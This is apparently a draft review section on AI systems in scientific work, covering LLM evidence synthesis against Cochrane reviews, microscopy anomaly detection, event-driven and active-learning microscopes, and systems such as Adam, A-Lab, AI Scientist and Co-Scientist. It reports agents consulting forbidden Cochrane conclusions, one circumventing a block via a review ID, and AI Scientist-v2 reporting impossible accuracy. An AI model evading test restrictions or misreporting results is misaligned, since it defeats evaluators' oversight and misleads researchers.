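Comparisons with experts show that current systems can restate findings, with the error rates given above. The evidence on how well they weigh conflicting findings is much less favourable.

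A system has to find a conflict between papers before it can weigh the evidence on each side. Skarlinski and colleagues built a system on PaperQA2 that extracts the claims from a paper and searches for published work that contradicts them. It flagged a claim from a 2010 study in which colorectal cancer patients with more of the protein LEF1 lived longer. A study published the next year found the opposite, and flagging the conflict does not settle which study a doctor should believe. When experts saw the system's evidence and reasoning, they agreed with 70 per cent of the contradictions it reported. Other experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing its reasoning, and they agreed with the system 60 per cent of the time and with one another 76 per cent. The system's explanations may therefore have persuaded some of the first group.

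The most direct test of weighing evidence is by Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They gave AI systems the questions from 268 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose experts gather the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a conclusion. The systems had to write their own conclusions. All the reviews were published after the training data of every model in the main comparison ended.

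The scoring breaks each conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, reduced if the review contradicts any. Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the system covers. If a system states ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If it also covers half of the review's conclusions, its recall is 0.5. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.52.

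OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best system in the main comparison, scored 0.508 with unrestricted web access. When Jung and colleagues blocked Cochrane's reviews, pages that mentioned Cochrane and search results dated after the review, its score fell to 0.337. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, scored 0.411 under the same restrictions. Cochrane's own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers. DR Tulu, an open agent from the Allen Institute for AI, which co-developed OpenScholar, scored 0.145.

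Some of the drop may come from the filter, which occasionally blocked legitimate pages. The scores are also noisy, since two doctors labelling facts for precision agreed only 69 per cent of the time, and the automated judge agreed with them about as often. But failures in combining the evidence were more common than errors in finding or choosing sources, appearing in 18 of 20 closely read agent logs compared with six. For example, agents presented very uncertain evidence as firm or gave an effect size that appeared in none of the sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* adds that research agents keep no usable record of how they weighed conflicting evidence, so a reader often cannot tell where a conclusion went wrong.

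These benchmarks offer almost no evidence about unstated links. Most of them reward agreement with a source, and under Jung and colleagues' scoring, a correct inference that the Cochrane experts had not made would lower a system's precision. The survey *From Automation to Autonomy* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which LLMs proposed hypotheses that the researchers considered novel and valid. Google's Co-Scientist, which researchers tried on a problem in antibiotic resistance, is designed to propose hypotheses.

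LLMs can therefore write sentences of the third and fourth kinds in the table, and can suggest a trial of fish oil as easily as they can summarise one. A literature benchmark cannot measure whether the links they propose are new and correct more often than those in a list of 5,000 candidates. Zheng and colleagues put literature review and much hypothesis generation on the same level, "LLM as Tool", because they sort systems by how much people direct them. A system can propose a new hypothesis without being more autonomous, if a person asked for it and will decide what happens to it.

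### Why novelty is hard to establish

Asking a current LLM to rediscover Swanson's link would prove nothing, because its training data almost certainly includes later discussions of his work. Less famous links raise the same doubt, because the idea may have appeared in the training data in a thesis, a conference abstract or a speculative sentence near the end of a paper. The model can then repeat the idea without any record of where it came from, and the result looks just like an inference.

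Giving a model a fixed set of papers does not ensure that its conclusions come from them. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that an LLM's evidence summary may reflect its training data rather than the papers retrieved for the task. A model given Swanson's two sets of papers could cite both and still have taken the connection between them from its training data.

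Jung and colleagues found that agents with web access also looked up the Cochrane conclusion, even when told not to. When Cochrane's pages were blocked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's identification number and used it to fetch the article from a different database, until the researchers prevented this.

Testing a model on material published after its training ended is a sensible precaution, but the ideas in that material may be older. Cochrane updates its reviews, and Jung and colleagues cite research showing that most conclusions stay the same over time. A model tested on a 2025 review may therefore have trained on an earlier version with much the same conclusion.

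Novelty also requires showing that no earlier paper makes the connection, and search systems are poor at establishing absence. Skarlinski and colleagues gave their contradiction finder 42 statements that they believed nobody had reported on, and it correctly answered "lack of evidence" for 98 per cent. It did worse when relevant evidence existed. On a test where half the statements contradicted a known paper, its overall accuracy was 73 per cent and it wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the true statements, which means it flagged only about 53 per cent of the false ones. A microbiologist who asked such a system whether anyone had already proposed her mechanism could not rely much on a "no".

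A stricter test would use a model whose training data ended before anyone published the link between A and C, search that data for earlier statements of the link, and block the model's web access. The model would still need the papers on A and B and the papers on B and C, in its training data or in the prompt, to be able to connect A to C.

---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: the researcher asked for confirmation that the OpenScholar preprint (S6) may be used, because the tool refused the* Nature *version and said not to look for it elsewhere. I saw no such confirmation, and the OpenScholar passages rest on that preprint, so please settle this before publishing. I did not use S9 or S10, which the researcher opened after the refusal.*

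## What does a microscopy anomaly detector decide?

An anomaly detector for microscope images compares each new image with a fixed collection of earlier ones and returns a number for how badly it fits. This is a much smaller task than establishing that an idea is new, which requires searching everything already written on the subject.

### Scoring an image

A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder, E, compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder, D, tries to rebuild the image from that list. Developers train the pair on normal images only. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which adds up the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones:

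s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The program flags the image if s(x) exceeds a threshold t.

In a simplified example, each image has four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and normal cells are bright in the middle. The decoder might reconstruct an ordinary image, (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1), as (0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2). Two pixels are each off by 0.1, so the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. It might reconstruct an image that is bright at the edges, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9), as (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3), because it was trained only on images with bright middles. That score is 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 1.04. With t set to 0.1, the program flags only the second image.

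*Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a short compressed list loses normal detail and blurs the result, while a longer one may let the network rebuild the anomaly as well, so the anomaly gets a low score. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) questions more broadly whether reconstruction error is a sound measure of how unusual an image is.

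A detector can instead measure distance in a feature space. A network φ converts each image into a list of features, and the score is their distance from the region where normal images lie. Deep SVDD trains φ to map normal images close to a centre c and scores an image x by s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖². PatchCore stores the features of many normal images and measures the distance to the nearest ones. When Cui and colleagues compared 23 detectors, feature methods did better overall than reconstruction methods.

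They also tested what happens when "normal" and "abnormal" change places. They drew circles on tissue images, densely on some and sparsely on others. FastFlow, a detector that estimates how probable an image's features are, separated the two groups perfectly when trained on the dense images. When trained on the sparse ones, it gave a dense image a higher anomaly score than a sparse one only about 3 per cent of the time. The test used just 32 large images. Both runs used the same two kinds of image and differed only in which kind was treated as normal.

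### A search for dead cells

Verma, Butter and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Extremely Rare Dead Cells in Fluorescence Microscopy Images*, tried anomaly detection on breast cancer cells. Experts had marked 243 of the 65,527 cells in the labelled images as dead (0.37 per cent). A blue dye marked the nuclei, a green dye entered dying cells, and a red dye confirmed the deaths. The anomaly detectors trained only on live cells, while the classifiers also trained on labelled dead ones. The table gives each method's best F1, the measure combining precision and recall that was used for the Cochrane test.

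| Method | What it learned from | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | Images of live and dead cells | 0.617 |
| Flag the brightest 1% in green and red | Nothing | 0.437 |
| Reconstruction from brightness measurements | Measurements of live cells | 0.361 |
| Autoencoder | Images of live cells | 0.155 |
| Deep SVDD | Images of live cells | 0.018 |

The brightness rule's results aren't strictly comparable with the autoencoder's, because its reported recall of 0.572 is impossible with the 53 dead cells in the test set but fits the full set of 243. Even so, the autoencoder did badly. It found about 15 per cent of the dead cells, and about 15 per cent of the cells it flagged were dead. Verma and colleagues conclude that dead nuclei overlap too much with healthy ones to stand out as statistical outliers. Debris and stray dye can also be bright enough to be mistaken for a dying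 cell.

Some of the false flags resulted from how the team set the threshold, t. They chose it so that 0.37 per cent of live cells would score above it, to match the share of dead cells in the data. In a test set of about 13,100 cells, that threshold should flag about 48 live ones. Even if the detector had caught all 53 dead cells, nearly half its flags would have been false.

Other dead cells never received a score. Of the 330 that the experts had marked, 87 did not match any cell that the segmentation software had outlined.

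### Rare anomalies and false flags

The problem gets worse when anomalies are rarer. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000,000 image tiles, of which 1,000 are anomalous. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the anomalies (its sensitivity) and flags 1 per cent of the normal tiles (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Normal | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
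| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9 per cent, are real, because normal tiles outnumber anomalous ones 999 to 1. The detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of normal tiles, but that is still 9,990 tiles.

With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false flags but misses more anomalies. If the change cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent and the sensitivity to 80 per cent, the laboratory would get 800 real flags and 999 false ones. About 44 per cent of the flags would then be real, but the detector would miss 200 anomalies instead of 50. Which setting is better depends on how much a missed anomaly matters compared with an hour of an expert's time, and that can't be determined from the images.

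The first setting could still be very useful. At ten seconds a tile, checking the 10,940 flagged tiles takes about 30 hours, while checking every tile would take nearly 2,800 hours.

Software can also save time by handling the clear cases. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025) converts an autoencoder's error into a probability that an image is faulty. Users can then discard the images with a high probability and inspect only those near 0.5. This works well when every anomaly is assumed to be a fault. In a search for new phenomena, though, the discarded images might contain one. In *A cell-level quality control workflow for high-throughput image analysis* (2020), Qiu, Zhou and colleagues warn that existing quality checks struggle to tell artefacts from real changes in cells and may throw away valid images.

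### What a flag leaves open

Suppose the microbiologist from the earlier example adds a fluorescent dye that the pump she suspects can carry. Most cells of the resistant strain stay dark, and the detector flags one that glows. The glow might come from a clump of dye on top of the cell, or the cell might be dead and leaking, or its pump might have failed, so that dye gets in and stays there. All three could produce the same score.

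She first has to find out whether the glow is an artefact. She could wash the sample and image it again, since a loose clump should move or disappear. If the glow remains, a second dye that enters only damaged cells, like the red one in Verma and colleagues' study, would help identify a dead cell. To test the failed-pump explanation, she could add a pump blocker. If pumping keeps the other cells dark, the blocker should make them glow too. If they stay dark, and the blocker is known to work, she has evidence against her explanation. The detector proposed none of these tests and would not use their results.

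Some detectors give reasons for a flag. Shpigler, Kolet and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for high-content image-based phenotypic cell profiling*, trained an autoencoder on measurements of untreated cells and then identified which relationships between measurements made a treated sample anomalous. For example, nuclei might normally grow in step with their cells but stop doing so after treatment. This would explain the score and provide a helpful clue, but someone would still have to find out what the treatment did to the nuclei. The method also improved the sorting of drugs by how they act, which is a choice among known mechanisms.

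### Event-driven microscopy

In the examples so far, the detector scores images the microscope has already recorded. In event-driven microscopy, a detection changes how the microscope records the next images.

The method deals with a trade-off between imaging speed and damage to the sample. Fluorescence microscopy needs bright light, which fades the dyes and harms living cells. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, divide within seconds, but minutes may pass between divisions. Slow imaging can miss a division, while constant fast imaging may ruin the sample before one happens.

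*Event-driven acquisition for content-enriched microscopy* (Mahecic, Stepp and colleagues, 2022) presents a microscope that changes its imaging speed by itself. *Intelligent microscope uses AI to capture rare biological events* (Freeman, 2022) describes the control loop.

1. The microscope takes a frame every five seconds.
2. A neural network produces a map of event scores. The score is high where a mitochondrion is narrowing and a protein involved in division, DRP1, has gathered.
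3. If the score passes an upper threshold, the microscope speeds up to 3.8 frames a second.
4. When the score falls below a second threshold, the microscope slows down again.

On average, the microscope switched to fast imaging nine times per run, for about ten seconds each time. It captured narrower constrictions than fixed-speed imaging did, and the dyes lasted longer than under constant fast imaging.

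This is a closed loop, because each image can change the next setting without a person's decision. But the network is not strictly an anomaly detector, because it learned from labelled examples of the event the biologists wanted. Its training didn't teach it to flag events they had never thought of. It also responds to appearance. It recognised dividing bacteria without further training, probably because their constrictions look similar.

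A later system from the same laboratory makes the choice of threshold explicit. Stepp, Tortarolo and colleagues (2026), in *Smart hybrid microscopy for cell-friendly detection of rare events*, watch the cells with phase contrast, a gentler technique that needs no dye, and turn on fluorescence only after a detection. In their tests, five minutes of fluorescence at one frame a second damaged the nuclear envelope in half the cells, while an hour of phase contrast did no measurable harm. A false alarm therefore costs much more than another minute of watching. They selected networks with a score that strongly favours precision (P) over recall (R):

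F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), with β = 0.1

A network with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.88 on this measure. One with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9 scores 0.60, although its ordinary F1 score is higher (0.72 versus 0.45). The biologists chose to favor precision over recall before imaging began.

They also had to correct the detector. Folds and ruffles in the cell membrane kept triggering it for long periods, so they gave the network a memory of earlier frames. They estimate that the improved version needs 20 fluorescence frames per division, compared with about 192 under continuous imaging.

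One experiment by Stepp and colleagues makes it especially clear which work the microscope did and which the biologists did. Earlier research had reported that mitochondria touching fat droplets differ from others in how they produce energy. The microscope detected the contacts and switched on a dye that shows the voltage across the mitochondrial membrane. The biologists then compared the mitochondria at the contacts with others nearby, found no difference, and noticed that this conflicted with the earlier reports. The microscope would have recorded the contacts in the same way whether or not the mitochondria differed.

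Letting a detector control the recording also affects the evidence. Stepp and colleagues caution that biases in the network may carry over into the data. If the network missed one kind of division, the microscope would take few detailed images of that kind, which could then seem rarer than it is. *Intelligent microscopy*, the original team's account of their work, adds that every run has its own pattern of fast and slow imaging, so comparisons between experiments need careful randomisation and large datasets.

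### Active-learning microscopy

An event-driven microscope switches between a few settings. In active-learning microscopy, a model chooses among thousands of places to measure and updates its predictions after each measurement. Self-driving laboratories can use a similar loop to choose recipes.

Sergei Kalinin's group built such a system for ferroelectrics, materials with an internal electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. Liu, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental discovery of structure-property relationships in ferroelectric materials via active learning*, used a microscope with a fine electrical tip. The microscope can quickly map the material's domains, which are regions with a single direction of polarisation. At any point it can also sweep the voltage up and down and record a hysteresis loop, a curve that shows how the polarisation switches. The loops are slow to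 record, so the problem is choosing where to record them.

1. The microscope maps the whole area, and the software cuts out a small patch of the map around each point.
2. The microscope records loops at a few points.
3. A neural network reduces each patch to a few numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to give similar results, uses these to predict a chosen property of the loop at every unmeasured point. It also gives an uncertainty for each prediction.
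4. An acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one value per point, and the microscope measures the point with the highest value.
5. The software adds the result to its data, retrains the model and chooses again.

Liu and colleagues used an acquisition function called expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new measurement should exceed the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the largest loop area so far is 10. At point A the model predicts 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and at point B it predicts 8 with a standard deviation of 3. The expected improvement is about 0.0004 at A and 0.45 at B. The microscope measures B, even though the predicted value there is lower, because the loop area at B could well be much larger than 10.

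The operator decides which property the loop should target. *Bayesian Active Learning for Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2022) describes two ways to divide the work between the operator and the software. In a direct experiment, the operator specifies the structures to examine, such as the walls between domains. In an inverse experiment, the operator specifies a response, and the software looks for the structures that produce it.

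The inverse kind comes closer to investigating an anomaly. If point B gave a huge loop, the model would raise its predictions for similar patches and probably measure some of them next. Repeated large loops would make a one-off glitch an unlikely explanation, which would help separate a phenomenon from an artefact. But the model would have learned only that certain shapes go with large loops. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations hold only for the same material and microscope settings, and cannot be used to work out what would happen if someone changed the material.

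The researchers ran the search on two kinds of loop, on-field and off-field, and the software chose largely different points for each. From this, they inferred their main finding, that different mechanisms dominate the two kinds. The software supplied the two sets of points but did not represent any mechanism that another measurement could contradict.

A different acquisition function could change that. If the software had two physical explanations, it could measure at a point where they predicted different loops and lower its confidence in whichever one failed. The 2022 review includes "hypothesis learning" in its subtitle, so the group was already moving in this direction. Such a program would be testing hypotheses, but if people had written both explanations, it could reject both and have nothing to replace them with.

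## What do systems called AI scientists do that these tools do not?

A microscope that chose its measurements to distinguish between two physical explanations could reject both but could not propose a new one. The builders of AI scientists want software that supplies the explanations as well as the tests, though their systems vary greatly in how much of this they do. Adam, a robot from 2009, tested ideas about yeast genes, and A-Lab, from 2023, made inorganic powders. The AI Scientist, Co-Scientist and Robin, all described in *Nature* in 2026, use LLMs to propose and plan research.

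### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Baker's yeast had orphan enzymes, meaning enzymes whose chemical reactions biologists knew but whose genes they had not found. King's group chose the problem of finding these genes and gave Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 small molecules. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth media and conditions.

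Adam did the rest of the cycle itself.

1. It searched biological databases for genes that might encode an orphan enzyme, and wrote each idea as a logical statement of the form "gene G encodes enzyme E".
2. It used the metabolic model to deduce what should happen to the growth of yeast without gene G when the yeast received particular nutrients.
3. It planned experiments to test those predictions.
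4. Its robot arms took strains from a freezer, grew them on plates and measured their growth at least every half hour.
5. It compared the growth curves and calculated how likely so clear a difference was to arise by chance.
6. As King describes it, Adam then revised the probabilities of its hypotheses.

Suppose, to simplify, that an orphan enzyme makes a nutrient the cell needs. If gene G encodes the enzyme, yeast without G should grow slowly and speed up when the robot adds the nutrient, while normal yeast should hardly change. If both strains respond alike, the hypothesis loses support. In real yeast, the differences in growth are small because a second gene can often partly compensate for the missing one.

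Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 18 passed the usual statistical threshold (P < 0.05). About one false hypothesis in 20 would pass that threshold by chance, but nine of the 18 had P values below 0.0001. Twelve of the 18 had no earlier evidence supporting them.

The literature already contained strong evidence for six of the 20. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The six served as an accidental check on the method. Adam got five right, and the sixth was one of the two hypotheses that missed the threshold. One of Adam's successes may be an error, since the gene has a known function that could explain the change in growth.

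Growth is indirect evidence, so people also purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. All three proteins carried out that enzyme's reaction in a test tube.

These experiments tested explanations, and the growth curves could have counted against any of them. But every hypothesis had the same form. Adam could propose a different gene, but it could not propose that the metabolic model was wrong and the reaction did not happen. King's group accepted that the knowledge Adam had gained was modest. They also addressed the objection that the discoveries were already implicit in how they had set up the problem, replying that the lysine result, at least, was not trivial because it bears on a puzzle about 50 years old.

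### Eve, and the difference between optimising and explaining

The group's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe how Eve first tests a random part of a chemical library and retests the compounds that seem to work. It then fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. Like the active-learning microscope, Eve uses the predictions and their uncertainties to choose what to test next. It tests compounds in batches of 64 and refits the formula after each batch.

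Williams and colleagues call the formulas hypotheses, and in a limited sense they are, since testing a new compound can prove a prediction wrong. But Eve is built to find the best compounds in a fixed library. Mathematically, it searches a set of options X for the x with the highest score f(x). A compound that does nothing just gets a low score, and Eve can finish with an excellent compound but no explanation of why it works.

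Testing an explanation requires at least two accounts that predict different results. Say Adam starts with even odds that gene G encodes the missing enzyme. If G does, the nutrient should restore growth 90 per cent of the time, and if it doesn't, growth should recover 20 per cent of the time for other reasons. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after growth recovers:

P(G | recovery) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

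If growth does not recover, the probability falls to about 0.11. Either result is useful, and fast growth is no better than slow growth. If both accounts predicted recovery 90 per cent of the time, the experiment would leave the probability at 0.5, however well the yeast grew.

King traces AI scientists back to Adam and self-driving laboratories back to Eve. The second claim needs a caveat, because Eve's best-known finding seems to owe little to its closed loop. Eve found that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated for cancer, blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite. Williams and colleagues used Eve's exhaustive mode, which tests every compound in turn, to search for new uses of existing drugs. People also engineered the yeast strains for each test, at about a month's work and $15,000 apiece, and confirmed the TNP-470 result with separate enzyme tests.

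### A-Lab's closed loop

A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days in which A-Lab tried to make compounds that existing databases predicted to be stable.

People set the rules for choosing A-Lab's targets. Each compound had to be on or very near the "convex hull", meaning that no mixture of neighbouring compounds with the same overall composition has appreciably lower energy. It also had to be stable in air and absent from the data used to train A-Lab's recipe software.

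For each target, one model proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published syntheses of similar materials, and another suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product. They measured it by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software used this pattern to work out which compounds were present and in what proportions. If the target made up half of the product or less, A-Lab chose another recipe.

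A-Lab chose these follow-up recipes by a principle that people had supplied: powders tend to react two at a time, and a recipe should avoid intermediate compounds that release little energy when they react to form the target. One route to a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, went through intermediates with only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom left to release. A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate with 77 thousandths left, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. It also recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds, so that it could skip recipes whose outcome it could already infer.

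Most of the successes came before this stage. By the current count, A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, and recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of those 36. The later search added the other six and improved the yield of three more.

A-Lab's failures show how fixed its search was. Eleven of the 17 targets it failed to make involved slow reactions. A chemist would normally grind the product again and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but A-Lab's search did not include those options. When people tried them by hand, they made two more of the targets.

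### The dispute over new materials

The article first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) and claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious problems with it on social media within days, then reanalysed the data with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University.

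Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had made no new materials. They say that most of the products were wrongly identified, and that the few correctly identified ones were compounds other chemists had already reported.

The main problem was disorder. The Materials Project, the database behind A-Lab's targets, holds only ordered structures. For a crystal with two sets of positions for metal atoms, it might predict a compound with iron in one set and manganese in the other. In a furnace, the two metals may instead scatter at random over both sets, forming a material that chemists may have known for decades. Because the database lacks this disordered version, the ordered one looks like an undiscovered compound. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were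 probably known disordered materials. X-ray diffraction may not distinguish the two versions, because atoms with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally.

Leeman and colleagues also objected to how A-Lab tested its conclusions. Its software checked whether the target material could account for the diffraction pattern, but they say that a claim of a new material must also be tested against every known material that might plausibly have formed. If a chemist heats elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, the pattern might instead come from a mixture of XY and YZ. If known compounds explain the data well enough, there is no reason to infer a new one.

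A-Lab was better at optimising than at explaining. It did reasonably well at searching for the recipe that yields the most target compound. Identifying the resulting powder requires comparing rival explanations, and the search depends on the answer because the software can't maximise the yield of a compound it has misidentified.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data. According to Chemistry World, he acknowledged that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty, which has to be true whoever does the analysis.

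In a later *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), the team said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The reanalysis supported A-Lab's conclusion in 36 cases and was inconclusive in the other four, which changed the success count from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

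The 36 confirmations and the criticism conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides count different things. The corrected article counts a synthesis as a success if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues count many of those disordered versions as materials that chemists already had, and the critics have largely won the argument about novelty. The two sides still disagree about some samples. The critics think mixtures of known compounds fit certain patterns better, whereas A-Lab's team found that the target was needed to explain all 36 patterns.

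In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds and applied a stricter standard, counting a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three met the standard, and ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones. The team melted mostly metallic ingredients together in an electric arc, while A-Lab baked oxides and phosphates, so the result is not direct evidence about A-Lab's samples, but it suggests that disorder is a common problem for anyone who works from these databases.

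*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between computing a candidate, completing a synthesis and confirming the product's identity. A-Lab's robots completed the syntheses. Its software identified many of the products well enough to guide the next recipe, but people had to establish what the laboratory had made and whether it was new.

### The AI Scientist, from idea to manuscript

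The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), works only on machine learning, where a computer can run the experiments. A person chooses the research area. An LLM then builds up a collection of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and discards those that look too much like published work. It writes code, runs the experiments and takes notes on the results. Finally, it writes a paper from the notes and plots, and a separate program reviews the paper.

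In the more open-ended version, the system writes many variants of its code and carries the best-performing one into the next stage. Much of this is optimisation, including a stage that only tunes settings. The last stage, however, removes one part of a method at a time to see which part produces the effect. This is called ablation, and it can test an explanation. If an improvement credited to a new component remains after that component is removed, the explanation is wrong.

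The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. Two of the papers did not meet the standard for acceptance. The third scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed, and the organisers said that it would very probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned.

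Sakana AI, the company behind the project, describes the submissions as unedited and fully AI-generated, though people did choose among the outputs. Lu and colleagues report that they selected the most promising ones by hand at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code implemented the idea and the formatting was correct. Checking that code implements an idea is a scientific judgement that people made here. Lu and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but an unattended system would also have to choose which papers to submit.

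The workshop was also fairly easy to get into. It accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. The main conference accepted 32 per cent, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three submitted papers would have qualified for it. The workshop also sought interesting negative results, and the successful paper reported one.

Lu and colleagues also present evidence that the papers improve with newer LLMs, but the scores come from their own automated reviewer. Overall, this reviewer matches conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent on papers from 2025. However, it tends to err towards acceptance, while human reviewers tend to err towards rejection. It would have accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers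 in an earlier study. Rising scores from such a lenient reviewer are weaker evidence of improvement than a rising acceptance rate would be.

Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, contrasts the system with AI that predicts protein structures or analyses medical images. In UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), he calls it the first AI shown to go through the entire research process on its own. Adam had gone from hypothesis to physical experiment and back 17 years earlier, so the claim holds only if the process includes choosing a topic within a field and writing the paper. These are real additions, but they also make errors harder to see, because a finished paper looks the same whether or not the experiment was sound. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes an outside test in which a later version, AI Scientist-v2, reported up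 to 100 per cent accuracy on data so noisy that such a score was impossible.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist concentrates on the hypothesis step. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and several LLM agents propose, criticise, combine and rank hypotheses. According to Google's 2025 preprint, an LLM ranks the hypotheses by comparing two at a time, sometimes after a simulated debate, and the winner gains points under the Elo rating system used in chess.

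In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,200 should beat one rated 1,400 about 24 per cent of the time. If it wins, it gains K × (1 − 0.24) points, where K sets how much one result can change a rating. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, the gain is about 24 points.

In Co-Scientist's tournament, an LLM decides which hypothesis wins each match, unlike in chess, where the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A high rating therefore means that a hypothesis compares well in argument, and a hypothesis can rank first without being tested against any new observation. The ranking helps researchers choose what to test, but the testing has to be done in a laboratory.

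In one test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists helped choose which to pursue, and laboratory researchers tried them on leukaemia cells. According to the preprint, three of five drugs in one group inhibited the cells, as did KIRA6, a compound from a second group chosen because nobody had linked its compounds to this leukaemia.

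The hits are encouraging but hard to interpret, because many compounds that harm cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients. To judge whether the ranking helped, we would also want to know how often drugs chosen by specialists alone, or drugs ranked lower in the tournament, would have worked in the same test. The task was also closer to Eve's than to Adam's, since a drug that kills the cells is a good result whether or not the proposed mechanism is right.

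The antibiotic-resistance case did involve an explanation. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses and can carry harmful genes. The same pieces appear in quite different bacterial species, although the viruses usually infect only a narrow range of hosts. The group had worked out why but had not yet published the answer. The DNA builds its own shell and then attaches tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Co-Scientist, given a short description of the problem, produced the same explanation within days and ranked it first.

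*New Scientist* pointed out in 2025 that much of the answer was already in print. A 2023 paper from the same group had reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had received that paper as background. Penadés acknowledged that the parts had appeared separately. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the tails come from viruses of different species. Like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, this was a real inference, but a much smaller one than "solved in days what took years" implies. The researchers had spent most of those years on experiments, and their unpublished results showed that the top-ranked hypothesis was correct.

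### Robin's treatment for dry macular degeneration

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco, analyses the results of the experiments it proposes, unlike Co-Scientist. According to Undark, Robin searched the literature, identified a possible treatment for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments and analysed the data.

People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, in which cells at the back of the eye deteriorate. According to FutureHouse's 2025 preprint, Robin suggested helping a layer of support cells, the retinal pigment epithelium, to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cultured cells and returned the data. Robin analyzed the data and picked out a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. It then suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan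 already prescribed for glaucoma. Ripasudil performed better than the first drug in the cultured cells.

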